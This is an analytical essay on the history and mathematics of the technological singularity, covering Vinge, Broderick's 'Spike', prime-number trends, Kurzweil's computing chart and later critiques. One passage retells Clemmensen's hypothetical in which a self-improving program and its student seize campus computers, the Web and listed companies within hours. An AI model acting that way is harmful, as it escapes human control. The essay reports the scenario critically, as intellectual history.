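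Nobody knew how much hardware a mind requires. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the smaller gap takes 15 years to close and the larger one 50. As long as that trend lasts, estimates that differ by a factor of ten million put the date only 35 years apart. Vinge thought that if the gap was the larger one, hardware might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of such complex machines, and the singularity might never come.

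Broderick (2001), in *What is the singularity?*, quoted Vinge's explanation of why he chose the word "singularity". Vinge meant a place where a model of physical reality fails, and he liked that nobody can know what happens in or near many of the singularities of general relativity. He did not choose the word to suggest a quantity that becomes infinite, and he added: "I don't necessarily see any vertical asymptotes." A curve plotted against time has a vertical asymptote at a date if it goes to infinity as that date approaches, as a hyperbola does. Vinge repeated the point in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*.

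His singularity is therefore a limit on foresight, and no chart can confirm or refute it directly. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to organise a focused discussion of the concept. Vinge replied in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998) that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any in the past. Hanson gave up and complained, in a message that Lorrey (1998) quoted, that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

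### A short word and a picture

Broderick was an Australian novelist, editor and critic with a doctorate on the semiotics of fiction and science, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Broderick, Damien*. Black Gate's *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* (2025) reports that he died in April 2025, three days before his 81st birthday. His book *The Spike: Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future* first came out in Australia in 1997. SF Encyclopedia lists the 2001 American edition as revised, with the subtitle *How Our Lives Are Being Transformed by Rapidly Advancing Technologies*.

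Broderick announced the name "the Spike" on 1 December 1996, when he had written about half the book. He did so in a message headed *Extropian Form Letter* to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to use technology to extend human life and intelligence. He later explained in *Singularity/Spike/whatever* (Broderick, 2002) that people remember and repeat short words more easily than long ones, and that "one syllable beats five". He also argued that "singularity" means nothing to most people outside mathematics and physics, while "spike" at least calls up a picture.

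Broderick took the image of the Spike from his own sketches. In *That swell spike*, Broderick (2001) recalled drawing several technological curves that stayed fairly flat for thousands of years, then rose steeply in the last few hundred years or even the last few decades. He printed such a curve in the book's first chapter, *The Headlong Rush of Time*, and called it exponential. He correctly explained that the rise from 1 to 2 takes as long as the rise from 1,000 to 2,000, and that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand.

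Broderick then wrote that steps of a million follow "a short time later". But a quantity needs about twenty doublings to grow a millionfold, ten to get from one to a thousand and ten more to get from a thousand to a million. With a doubling time of 18 months, each of those climbs takes 15 years. On the same page he wrote that progress "quickly roars straight up" at some time between 2030 and 2100, but there is no date at which an exponential curve turns vertical.

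Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, objected to the name because a spike goes up and then comes straight down again. He said a step or a vertical wall would be a better image. In *Singularity/Spike/whatever*, Broderick (2002) admitted that audiences usually raised the same objection and that it was the term's main drawback. He kept the word because he thought nobody would want to hear about a coming Wall.

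Broderick (1997) reports in *THE SPIKE reviewed* that the first edition received surprisingly few reviews in the Australian press, two of them venomous, before the Melbourne newspaper *The Age* published a favourable one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a member of the Extropians list who later became a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, called it a fine book in *Review of "The Spike"* (1997), but also wrong, as he thought any book about the future must be. He complained that Broderick kept describing life after the singularity in human terms, which is a fair criticism, since Broderick held that nobody could see that far.

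Vinge's term eventually became more common than Broderick's. By March 2002 Kurzweil was writing of the coming era, "I call it 'the Singularity'". Broderick (2002), in *The organizational invariance principle*, replied that he had recently driven a self-powered vehicle that he called "a bicycle", annoyed that Kurzweil seemed to be taking credit for an existing term.

### Spike or swell

Others on the list soon gave "spike" a narrower meaning. In May 1998 they were arguing about how quickly superhuman intelligence would arrive. The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg (1998), in *Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, doubted that a single breakthrough could set off a sudden process that left everyone but its initiator behind, since nothing like it had ever happened. The systems expert Dan Clemmensen (1998), in *Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, believed that it could. He called his own view the "spike" and Sandberg's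 the "swell", and compared them roughly as follows.

| | Spike | Swell |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | One person, or a few | Much of the research community, or society as a whole |
| How long it takes | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
| Superintelligences afterwards | One | Probably many |

Clemmensen and Sandberg disagreed about whether one gain in intelligence makes the next gain easy. Clemmensen thought that a person working with the right software could become intelligent enough to find further improvements alone. As he described Sandberg's view, every improvement runs into hard problems in another field. A better screen interface might help network engineers, but they would still need a laboratory full of specialists to make their own advance. Clemmensen conceded that history favoured the swell, because printing, the computer and the graphical interface had all made people more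 capable without starting a runaway increase in intelligence. He answered that the past is no guide because a spike can happen only once. If so, history can't count against his view, but the argument gives no reason to expect a spike.

Broderick (1998), in *Spike or Swell*, objected to this use of his word. He had meant it only as a "media-memorable synonym" for Vinge's term, and said the central idea was that exponential change creates a horizon beyond which people cannot usefully speculate. He did not expect the break to come overnight or even within a year. In the same discussion, Sandberg (1998) pointed out that the others were debating speed, which is a separate question from how far ahead anyone can see. Clemmensen (1998) apologised and went back to calling his own scenario a "phase change", like the sudden freezing of very cold water.

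When the philosopher Max More said in 2001 that he too expected a swell, Broderick answered that the difference was a matter of perspective, because change that feels like a powerful swell to people living through it would look like a spike on any chart covering much more than a century. The arithmetic supports him. If an economy grows at 3% a year and is plotted on a square chart with a vertical axis from zero to the present value, the line at the right-hand edge climbs at about 31 degrees when the chart covers 20 years, 71 degrees when it covers a century and 89.8 degrees when it covers 10,000 years. But since any steady growth looks like a spike on a long enough chart, the picture can't settle the argument between Clemmensen and Sandberg.

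Broderick also told the list that the Spike, like all horizons, "will recede as we approach it". That is true of exponential growth. Suppose people can foresee the future only until technology has improved a thousandfold. If it doubles every 18 months, that limit always lies 15 years ahead. Under hyperbolic growth, the limit hardly moves and stays just short of the date at which the curve becomes infinite, so people eventually reach it. A receding horizon is therefore hard to reconcile with an event that arrives between 2030 and 2100.

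In *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, Yudkowsky (1997) estimated that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date of the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020, one year earlier for each year that passed. He extended that trend to 2008, when the expected date would match the current date, and found the argument "strangely compelling". Finney replied that the singularity always seemed to be 20 to 30 years away, and asked for evidence that forecasts made in 1980 had put it in 2035.

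### Whether the curve goes straight up

An exponential curve never becomes vertical, but Broderick described the Spike in words that fit a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. In *STINE*, Broderick (1997) posted a passage from the first edition that defines an asymptote as a curve that nears the vertical in shorter and shorter times until it "rips through the top of the graph". Mathematicians use the word for the line a curve approaches, but the behaviour he described is hyperbolic. He was writing there about Stine's speed forecast, which he called "totally bogus". In 2002 he used almost the same image for the Spike itself, whose curve "tears away through the top of the graph". The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (1997) was more exact. He saw several trends accelerating hyperbolically that seemed to reach an asymptote in the first half of the twenty-first century, and he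 took this as a sign of a fundamental transition rather than of actual infinity.

Two mechanisms drive the curve in Broderick's book. One is the stack of S-curves, which he took from a lecture Vinge gave to computer scientists in San Diego in February 1995. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) reports Vinge's argument that each technology levels off but another takes over, so their sum keeps rising. This is the same idea as Stine's envelope, and the curve becomes infinite only if the intervals between technologies shrink fast enough that their total length is finite.

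Broderick passed over a warning about such stacks in one of the lecture's own figures. According to the lecture, the number of Internet nodes was growing by 30% a month and could continue to do so for a long time. There were about five million nodes in early 1995, so at that rate there would have been one for every person on Earth by the spring of 1997. The actual number was then about 20 million, because the network was doubling about once a year.

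The other mechanism is AI that designs its own successors, and it can make the intervals shrink. Suppose an AI needs a time d to design a machine that thinks r times as fast, and the new machine does the same amount of design work r times as quickly. All the later designs together then take

d + d/r + d/r² + … = d · r/(r − 1)

With d at 18 months and r at 2, infinitely many generations fit into three years, so growth is hyperbolic, with a true vertical asymptote. Clemmensen described something similar in a passage that Broderick quotes, writing that the curve would change from exponential to "hyper-exponential". He added that this was not a mathematical singularity but would be so fast that nobody could tell the difference.

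The sum is finite only if the work each design requires grows more slowly than the designers' speed. If every generation requires r times as much work as the one before, the two effects cancel, each design takes d, and growth is exponential again. The sum also assumes that a quick enough mind can shorten every step. If building and testing a machine takes three months however clever its designer is, at most four generations fit into a year, and growth settles into an exponential that doubles every three months. In 2001 Broderick said he was agnostic about a sudden takeoff because he did not know what delays the physical world would impose.

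Vinge described an even slower case in 1998, without claiming it was true. The usefulness of software might increase only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of hardware power would add the same small amount of usefulness. Exponential growth in hardware power would then produce only linear progress.

Self-improving AI closes part of the gap between Broderick's exponential and his vertical line, because it gives a reason to expect the growth rate itself to rise. That rise would appear as an upward bend on a logarithmic chart. Computing power that grew sixteenfold every year would look like a spike to anyone. How far the bend would go depends on how much harder each design is than the last and how long each physical step takes. Researchers cannot get those figures from past hardware trends, because people did most of the designing.

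### Routes to the Spike and futures without one

Broderick thought several technologies might bring about the Spike. An AI might take charge of its own development once hardware was fast enough, which technological optimists expected to happen between 2005 and 2030. People might connect their brains to computers. Nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of goods molecule by molecule, might supply the hardware for both. Its main advocate, the engineer Eric Drexler, expected it to transform the world by itself. Broderick thought these technologies would probably need one another. A machine as capable as a brain, for example, might require nanotechnology, or at least a complete command of biology.

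The most detailed route to the Spike in the 2001 edition is Clemmensen's. A student at MIT, programming at two in the morning, connects a decision-support program to a store of knowledge and has the program improve itself. Together they improve the operating system and then the student's hacking program. By four they have taken over the computers on campus, by six they are running on the whole Web, and by the end of the trading day the student controls a collection of companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Clemmensen had predicted such a superintelligence by 1 May 2006. Hanson called the idea wishful thinking, because computers had been joining the Internet for years with no sign of a takeoff. Broderick found the date preposterous but thought the critical combination might still come together one day.

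Clemmensen also argued that nobody can predict the date of a singularity ten years ahead, since most of the necessary change happens in the last year. Broderick was persuaded, but the argument is weak. If the doubling time is 18 months, only 37% of all growth up to a given date happens in the final year. The share exceeds half only if the doubling time is less than a year. Even then a forecast is possible. Half of the bacteria in a dish appear in the last generation, but a biologist who knows the doubling time can still work out when the dish will be full.

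The book also allows for futures in which no Spike occurs. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that consciousness depends on unknown physics in the brain, which no ordinary computer could reproduce. Vinge replied that engineers could copy the mechanism once they understood it, so Penrose's objection would imply only a delay. A general war might stop progress, and Vinge had put a plague war into his novel *Marooned in Realtime* to postpone his fictional singularity until after 2210. Growth might also collapse, as animal populations do when they outstrip their food.

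A less dramatic possibility is that progress as a whole follows one large S-curve. Sandberg called the point where such a curve begins to slow the Inflexion Point. He distinguished it from two other meanings of "singularity": the Prediction Horizon, past which events become too strange to foresee, and the Transcension, in which people become more than human. Yudkowsky praised this distinction in particular in his review. Much of the confusion about the Spike comes from treating the three as one event. The curve would look as steep at the Inflexion Point as it would just before the Transcension.

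Broderick's example of conservative forecasting was a 1996 US Air Force study, which used more than 200 participants and 3,300 pages to describe six versions of the year 2025. The boldest, "Digital Cacophony", combined enormous computing power, artificial organs and virtual reality with high-technology threats, social isolation and much anxiety. Broderick did not find it very bold, because none of the six included a truly discontinuous technology. By 2025, the cyber threats and anxiety in "Digital Cacophony" had arrived, but its electronic referenda and explosive economic growth had not.

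He was less critical of a British Telecommunications forecast from the same year, calling it modest. The company predicted that AI would emulate the human brain by 2016 and that the average Western lifespan would reach 100 years by 2020. Life expectancy in rich countries was about 80 in 2020.

### Broderick's doubts about the curves

Broderick had dismissed Stine's curves because they linked a handful of unrelated histories. He asked whether his own were also "just artifacts", arbitrary curves drawn through points that stood for different things. If each new computer was an independent achievement, he could not see why the points should fall so neatly on an exponential, with no sudden kink. He answered that an exponential is the next simplest curve to try after a straight line.

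That explains why people choose to fit an exponential but not why the data lie close to one. A better answer is that the points were never independent. Engineers used each generation of computers to design the next, and chip makers treated Moore's law as a target and planned their spending to meet it. The smoothness was real, but it depended on companies that could afford to keep meeting the target. Broderick came close to this answer when he described the commercial pressure to make every chip smaller and faster, but he still concluded that extending a curve is "nothing but guesswork and faith".

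Broderick expressed his uncertainty with a "bogosity" scale from one to ten, an intuitive measure of how much wishful thinking and outright trickery an idea contains. He gave the Flat Earth theory ten, cold fusion about nine, and evolution and relativity zero, although his scale started at one. The rising curve toward the singularity, his own book's thesis, got a five "for the moment", the same as parapsychology and the near-term prospects of nanotechnology. He had no method for calculating the score, but giving it was more candid than giving a forecast date with no margin of error.

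Moore's law held up well under this examination. The evidence that persuaded Broderick was the growth of the largest known prime number, which is the weakest argument in the chapter.

### How fast does the largest prime grow?

A prime number can be divided only by itself and 1, and finding very large ones takes a great deal of computing. In 1951 the largest known prime had 79 digits. In January 1998 volunteers in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, or GIMPS, found one with about 909,500 digits, and in June 1999 they found another with about 2.1 million. Drawing on an analysis by Greg Jones, an aerospace engineer, Broderick pointed out that while the number of digits had roughly doubled, the prime itself had grown as if it had doubled every eleven seconds for sixteen months. He concluded that the acceleration was "in fact speeding up".

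The calculation is correct. Both record primes are one less than a power of two, with exponents of 3,021,377 and 6,972,593, so the number doubled almost four million times in 490 days, or once every 10.7 seconds. Both measures can also be calculated for later records. Jones (2001), in *Record prime status*, reported the next record and calculated a doubling every 12 seconds. GIMPS (2024) announced a prime of 41,024,320 digits in October 2024.

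| Date of record | Digits | Doubling time of the digit count since the row above | Doubling time of the number itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 0.9 million | – | – |
| June 1999 | 2.1 million | 1.1 years | 11 seconds |
| November 2001 | 4.1 million | 2.6 years | 12 seconds |
| October 2024 | 41.0 million | 6.9 years | 6 seconds |

Since 2001 the primes' digit count has grown much more slowly in percentage terms than it did in the late 1990s, while the primes themselves have doubled about twice as often. The two columns differ because every extra digit multiplies a number by ten, which is about 3.3 doublings, however many digits it already has. The last column therefore measures only how many digits the searchers add per second. A typist who enters one random digit every second produces a number that doubles every 0.3 seconds, even though the typing does not accelerate.

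The digit count is the more sensible measure because it is closer to the work involved, but it doesn't measure computing power either. Checking a candidate with twice as many digits takes roughly four times as much computation, and there are about twice as many candidates to check. Searching up to twice as many digits therefore takes about eight times the computing power, or three doublings. If Moore's law were the only influence and computing power doubled every 18 months, the digit count would double every four and a half years. It grew faster in the 1990s partly because thousands of people lent their machines to the search. Luck also matters, and the record broken in October 2024 had stood for almost six years.

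Using a method of Jones's, Broderick gave a chance of nearly 80% that someone would find a prime of three million digits by November 2001. The prime of 4.1 million digits was discovered in the middle of that month. Broderick also observed that the record digit counts since 1951 made a remarkably straight line on a logarithmic chart, which means they had doubled about every 3.3 years. If that line had continued, the record in October 2024 would have had more than 400 million digits, about ten times the actual number.

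## Kurzweil's chart of computing power, 1999 to 2025

Kurzweil looked for acceleration in the price of computing, which is a much better guide to what machines can do than the number of digits in record primes, where Broderick looked for it. In January 1999 a member of Broderick's mailing list described a talk in which Kurzweil graphed the speed of computing devices since 1900, with a line that curved upward even on a logarithmic scale. Broderick (1999) answered that the graph was probably by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The guess was reasonable, since Moravec had published a similar chart and Kurzweil later listed Moravec's figures among his sources. But Kurzweil's version became the best-known evidence for a singularity in 2045.

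### From Moore's chips to Kurzweil's 49 machines

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild and later a founder of Intel, drew the first chart of this kind for the magazine *Electronics* in April 1965. He plotted the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least. That number had roughly doubled every year since 1959, and Moore extended the trend from about 60 components in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he revised his estimate of the doubling time to two years.

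Moravec plotted computing power per dollar instead, so he could include machines built long before the first chip. In *Mind Children* (1988) he started with the mechanical calculators of about 1900. He estimated that the human brain performs ten trillion operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2030.

Kurzweil printed his own chart in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Two years later Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, explained how he had made it. The horizontal axis shows the year. The vertical axis is logarithmic and shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after adjustment for inflation. The points are 49 well-known calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century, and they cover five kinds of hardware: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law applies only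 to the last of these. Kurzweil fitted the following formula to the points:

log₁₀ C = 6 · 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11

Here C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, and Y is the year. The formula gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and 2.5 billion a second in 2000. Kurzweil's line bends upward because his curve is a double exponential, with a doubling time that falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000.

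The bend depends heavily on the oldest machines, which are the hardest to compare with modern ones. A 1900 census tabulator counted holes in punched cards and could not run a program. If its true computing power was a tenth of the formula's value, the average doubling time over the next fifty years falls from 3.0 years to 2.5, and the bend becomes smaller.

In a talk published by the Computer History Museum (2009), Kurzweil said that the Great Depression, the world wars and the Cold War had left no visible mark on the line. But even a fairly large setback would be hard to see on this chart. If progress had stopped for five years when the doubling time was three years, computers would have fallen to about a third of the trend, which is only half a power of ten on a chart that covers more than fourteen. Governments also paid for some of the first electronic computers during the Second World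 War, so there is no reason to expect the war to have slowed the trend.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains the curve by treating technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage, just as engineers use today's computers to design better ones. Progress therefore speeds up exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on it, which raises the growth rate itself. Any single approach, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually reaches its limits. A new paradigm then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and exponential growth continues.

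He put the argument into a small mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumed that

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which gives an ordinary exponential. To produce the upward bend, he added the total spending on computing, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially too:

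N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is a double exponential. Because of an algebraic slip, the final formula in the 2001 essay simplifies to an exponential of t², in which the growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. Kurzweil corrected the slip in *The Singularity Is Near*.

The corrected model has a more serious problem. It makes the growth rate of computing power proportional to spending, but between 1950 and 2000 spending rose by a factor of many thousands, while the growth rate in Kurzweil's fitted curve rose by a factor of only 1.8. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, describes an industry that grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue. If the model were right, the curve would have bent upward far more sharply. Something must have cancelled nearly all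 the effect of the extra money, most likely the growing difficulty of each improvement, which Kurzweil left out.

### From cheap calculations to a date

To estimate when computers would match the human brain, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which his curve reaches for $1,000 in about 2023. He lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶ in the 2005 book but kept the date. The exact number matters little because the curve is so steep. If the brain does a thousand times as many calculations, a $1,000 machine matches it in 2031 instead.

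Kurzweil accepted that fast hardware would not be intelligent without the right software, which he expected to get mainly by copying the brain. He wrote in *The Six Epochs* that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. He expected scientists to understand every region of the brain in detail by about 2025, and to have good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected that by the end of that decade computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

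The date of 2045 comes from another calculation in the same book. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, equal to ten billion human brains. If people spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, the machines built in one year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. His formula reaches 10²⁶ in about 2049, a small discrepancy for a forecast of this kind.

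The chart supports only the hardware part of the argument. It contains no data on how fast neuroscience advances, and Kurzweil assumes that a billion times the computing power means a billion times the intelligence.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that this rate doubles every decade. The total depends on how one counts the progress within each decade. The table shows three methods, all using the same doubling time.

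| Rate used for each decade | 20th century | 2000 to 2025 | 2000 to 2090 | 21st century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at the start of the decade | 10 years | 50 years | 5,100 years | 10,200 years |
| Continuous growth | 14 years | 67 years | 7,400 years | 14,800 years |
| Rate at the end of the decade | 20 years | 100 years | 10,200 years | 20,500 years |
| Kurzweil's figures | 20 or 25 years | 100 years | 10,000 years | 20,000 years |

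Kurzweil almost certainly used the rate at the end of each decade. This method gives both his total for the century and his claim that a hundred years of progress would fit into the first 25. It also fits the figure for ninety years in Long Now's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of a talk he gave that September. For the twentieth century, he gave 20 years in the 2005 book, which matches this method, but 25 years in his 2001 essay and in Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*.

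This method counts the years from 2000 to 2010 as if the rate had already doubled on the first day. Continuous growth, which his theory describes, gives about 14,800 years.

One of Kurzweil's examples uses different arithmetic. In *The Six Epochs*, on the page that gives the 20,000-year total, he wrote that the world would make twenty years of progress by 2014 and another twenty in the seven years after that. For the same progress, the end-of-decade method gives intervals of ten and five years, while continuous growth gives 12.5 and 6.6, which is closer to his figures. Bess took his halving series from Kurzweil's two intervals, but under continuous growth with a ten-year doubling time, the intervals do not keep halving. The next two are 4.5 and 3.4 years.

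The choice of method adds far less uncertainty than the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. In *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2000), a mailing-list post, the reader Jim Fehlinger worked through the claim and found a smooth curve that gives 19,420 years of progress by 2100. Its doubling time is 9.6 years, and this reduction of about five months from a full decade accounts for nearly all the difference between the methods.

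Kurzweil's evidence for the ten-year figure was how long a quarter of Americans took to adopt each new means of communication. Radio took 31 years from 1897, and the World Wide Web took 7 years from 1991. Over the whole period, adoption time halved about every 44 years. Kurzweil got a halving time of nine years by using only the last step, from the mobile phone to the Web. With the 44-year figure, continuous growth gives about 240 years of progress in the twenty-first century. Adoption time is also a doubtful measure of technical progress, because the Web spread quickly partly as a result of millions of households already having a telephone line and a computer.

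CITP's *How Much Progress?* calculated that the 20,000-year claim requires progress to grow by 7% a year, and concluded that Kurzweil must be wildly wrong. Oddly, such growth would also mean that half of all technical progress up to the year 2000 took place in the 1990s. Econlib (2005) discussed a more practical test, which is whether productivity growth doubles every decade. If it was 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, it should have been 7% in the decade to 2015 and 14% in the decade to 2025. In the United States it averaged less than 2% in both. Kurzweil has long maintained that such statistics miss improvements in quality, but they would have to miss most of the growth for his figure to be right.

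Fehlinger noticed that these "years of progress" shrink in retrospect. On the curve he fitted, the forty years from 1960 to 2000 contained 237 years of progress at the 1960 rate. Heinlein had imagined useful household robots by 1970 in a novel written in 1956. Fehlinger thought Heinlein would have been disappointed to learn that centuries of progress had not produced them.

### Why Kurzweil rejected infinite growth

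In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil also considered equations that reach infinity at a finite date. If A stands for knowledge or ability, and its growth rate depends on a power of A,

dA/dt = kA^r

then growth is exponential when r is 1 and becomes infinite at a finite date whenever r is greater than 1. Moravec had explored such equations in the late 1990s, in correspondence with Vinge and Kurzweil. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* he was surprised to find that merely setting the exponent to 2 produced a singularity. Any exponent even slightly above 1 did so too, only later. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* he had tried weaker assumptions about how knowledge improves computers, and the singularity kept coming back.

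Kurzweil preferred

dA/dt = kA log A

He justified the logarithm as a network effect. The value of a network to each of its n users grows with log n, so the whole network is worth about n log n. Substituting u = log A into the equation gives du/dt = ku, so u grows exponentially and A grows as a double exponential.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general test that shows why the two equations behave so differently. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, considers any rule of the form dA/dt = f(A). The time needed to climb from a starting level A₀ to infinity is

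t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

This integral is finite for A² but grows without limit for A log A, so under the A log A rule A never becomes infinite in finite time. The boundary is very narrow, since raising the logarithm to the power of 1.01 makes the time finite. Ord found that Kurzweil had proposed the A log A rule long before him. Ord thinks it could describe AI researchers who each learn a little from all the others, so that each one's output grows with the logarithm of their number. But he warns that growth could easily drop below this narrow range if ideas become harder to find or researchers duplicate one another's work.

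Ord then gives a better reason to expect Kurzweil's type of curve. The equations above assume that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, a chip has to be designed and manufactured, or a model trained, before it can help to produce its successor. Any minimum length for this cycle rules out infinite growth, as in the earlier example of self-improving AI. Growth can still outpace an exponential, because a rule such as f(A) = A² gives a double exponential in steps of equal length. Ord considers it highly unlikely that the cycles could shrink towards zero, because manufacturing and training each take some minimum time.

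Kurzweil rejected the hyperbolic curves on the grounds that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. *singularity as phase transition* (2011) criticizes him for deriving the curves and then promptly dismissing them. The criticism has some force, because finite resources also rule out an endless double exponential, and Kurzweil put the capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. Both curves must eventually fail, so the limit is no reason to prefer one for the years before it is reached. Kurzweil also said that the data matched a double exponential, which is a stronger argument if the data really have the upward bend.

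### Is the singularity always near?

Kevin Kelly, the founder of The Technium, objected in his 2006 essay "The Singularity Is Always Near" that an exponential curve has no knee, so people at any date could have announced that a singularity was about to happen.

In a 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that technology was just reaching the knee of the curve. In its 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he wrote that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s.

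Kurzweil answered that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor, taken from the event horizon of a black hole, which outsiders cannot see past. In the *Epilogue* to the 2005 book, he writes that his singularity does not reach infinite levels of anything. This answer defends the date well. He chose 2045 because he expected machine intelligence to pass a stated level that year, and an exponential passes any given level on a particular date. But Kelly's objection does refute the passages in which Kurzweil calls the singularity the "nearly vertical phase" of growth. The stated level has also changed. In 2005 it was a billion times all human intelligence, created in one year, while in the 2024 book people extend their own minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

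### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and funded a large brain research institute, attacked the software part of the argument in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 *Technology Review* article written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because programmers would first need a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They said a "complexity brake" slows progress towards that understanding. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to learn anything further, so discoveries do not arrive at an exponential rate. They expected people still to be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

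Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design cannot be that complicated, because it has to fit into the genome. He estimated that the genome holds only about 50 million bytes after compression. He also pointed to IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year with knowledge it had extracted from millions of pages of text.

The genome argument is weak. A short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and the genome works only inside a cell that already has the machinery to carry it out. Biologists have had the complete genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1998 and its full wiring diagram since 1986, and they still cannot fully explain the behaviour of its 302 neurons. Watson was the better example, since engineers later built language models by training large networks on text, without needing a theory of the brain. Allen and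 Greaves correctly expected neuroscience to advance more slowly than computer chips, but they were wrong to think that machine intelligence depended on progress in neuroscience.

### Walsh and diminishing returns

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gave several objections in "The Singularity May Never Be Near", first published in 2016. One is that each improvement may be smaller than the last. If a machine's first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of its ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machine can improve itself forever without gaining more than 20 points in total.

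There is good evidence that improvements in computing do become harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This helps explain why the enormous rise in spending barely changed the growth rate in Kurzweil's data.

Kurzweil generally answers that success attracts more resources and that a new paradigm restores the old pace. The evidence from chips partly supports him, since growth continued for decades even though each step became harder. But companies sustained that growth by continually hiring more engineers, whose supply is limited unless AI can do their work.

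Diminishing returns lead to a ceiling only if they diminish quickly enough. Gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on have a finite total. Gains of 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on also shrink every time, but their total grows without limit. Ord shows that even gains this small would produce infinite growth in a finite time if the cycles shortened fast enough. Walsh's argument therefore shows that runaway improvement in AI is not inevitable, but it doesn't rule it out, because nobody has measured how fast returns diminish when machines do the research.

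### Waves within the curve

Modis and other critics object that growth in computing will level off like any S-curve. Kurzweil had expected this objection and accepted it for individual paradigms. He wrote that technology as a whole is different because its main resources are the tools from the previous stage and the variety of ideas and markets around it, and neither runs out the way a single paradigm does. His answer is a broader version of Stine's envelope.

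In 2021 David Burg and Jesse Ausubel found six such waves when they fitted a series of S-curves to the density of transistors on Intel's processors from 1959 to 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Over longer periods, these steps form part of Moore's smooth line.

The fit supports Kurzweil's description of the past but is less useful for prediction. An analyst who may add another S-curve whenever growth resumes can fit almost any rising series, and the fitted curves don't show whether a seventh wave will come. Kurzweil knew he needed a successor to flat silicon chips, and in 2001 he wrote that it was "obvious" what the sixth paradigm would be. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over as Moore's law ended, no later than 2019. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in many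 layers, but the processors that run AI are still mostly flat. Growth since 2001 has come from improving the fifth paradigm, especially by putting thousands of simple processors side by side.

### From a regularity to a destiny

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as treating an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. His own language gives critics reason to read him this way. In his talk at the Computer History Museum, he called the growth of computing power an "inexorable progression", and he calls his explanation for it the law of accelerating returns.

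Kurzweil defends his chart by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the pressure of the whole gas is very predictable. He argues that individual inventions are likewise unpredictable, but their combined effect is smooth. In his 2001 essay he described every point on the chart as a human drama of innovation and competition, and found it remarkable that so much chaos produced such regular trends.

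The comparison with gas molecules fails because chipmaking depends on so few companies. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so the behaviour of a few makes no difference to the whole. Only three companies now manufacture the most advanced processors, and all of them depend on one Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns. A war, an export ban or a bad investment at one of these firms could change the trend. Companies, unlike molecules, can also respond to forecasts. Randy Isaac, who led basic science at IBM, called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals", and companies can miss a goal when it becomes too expensive.

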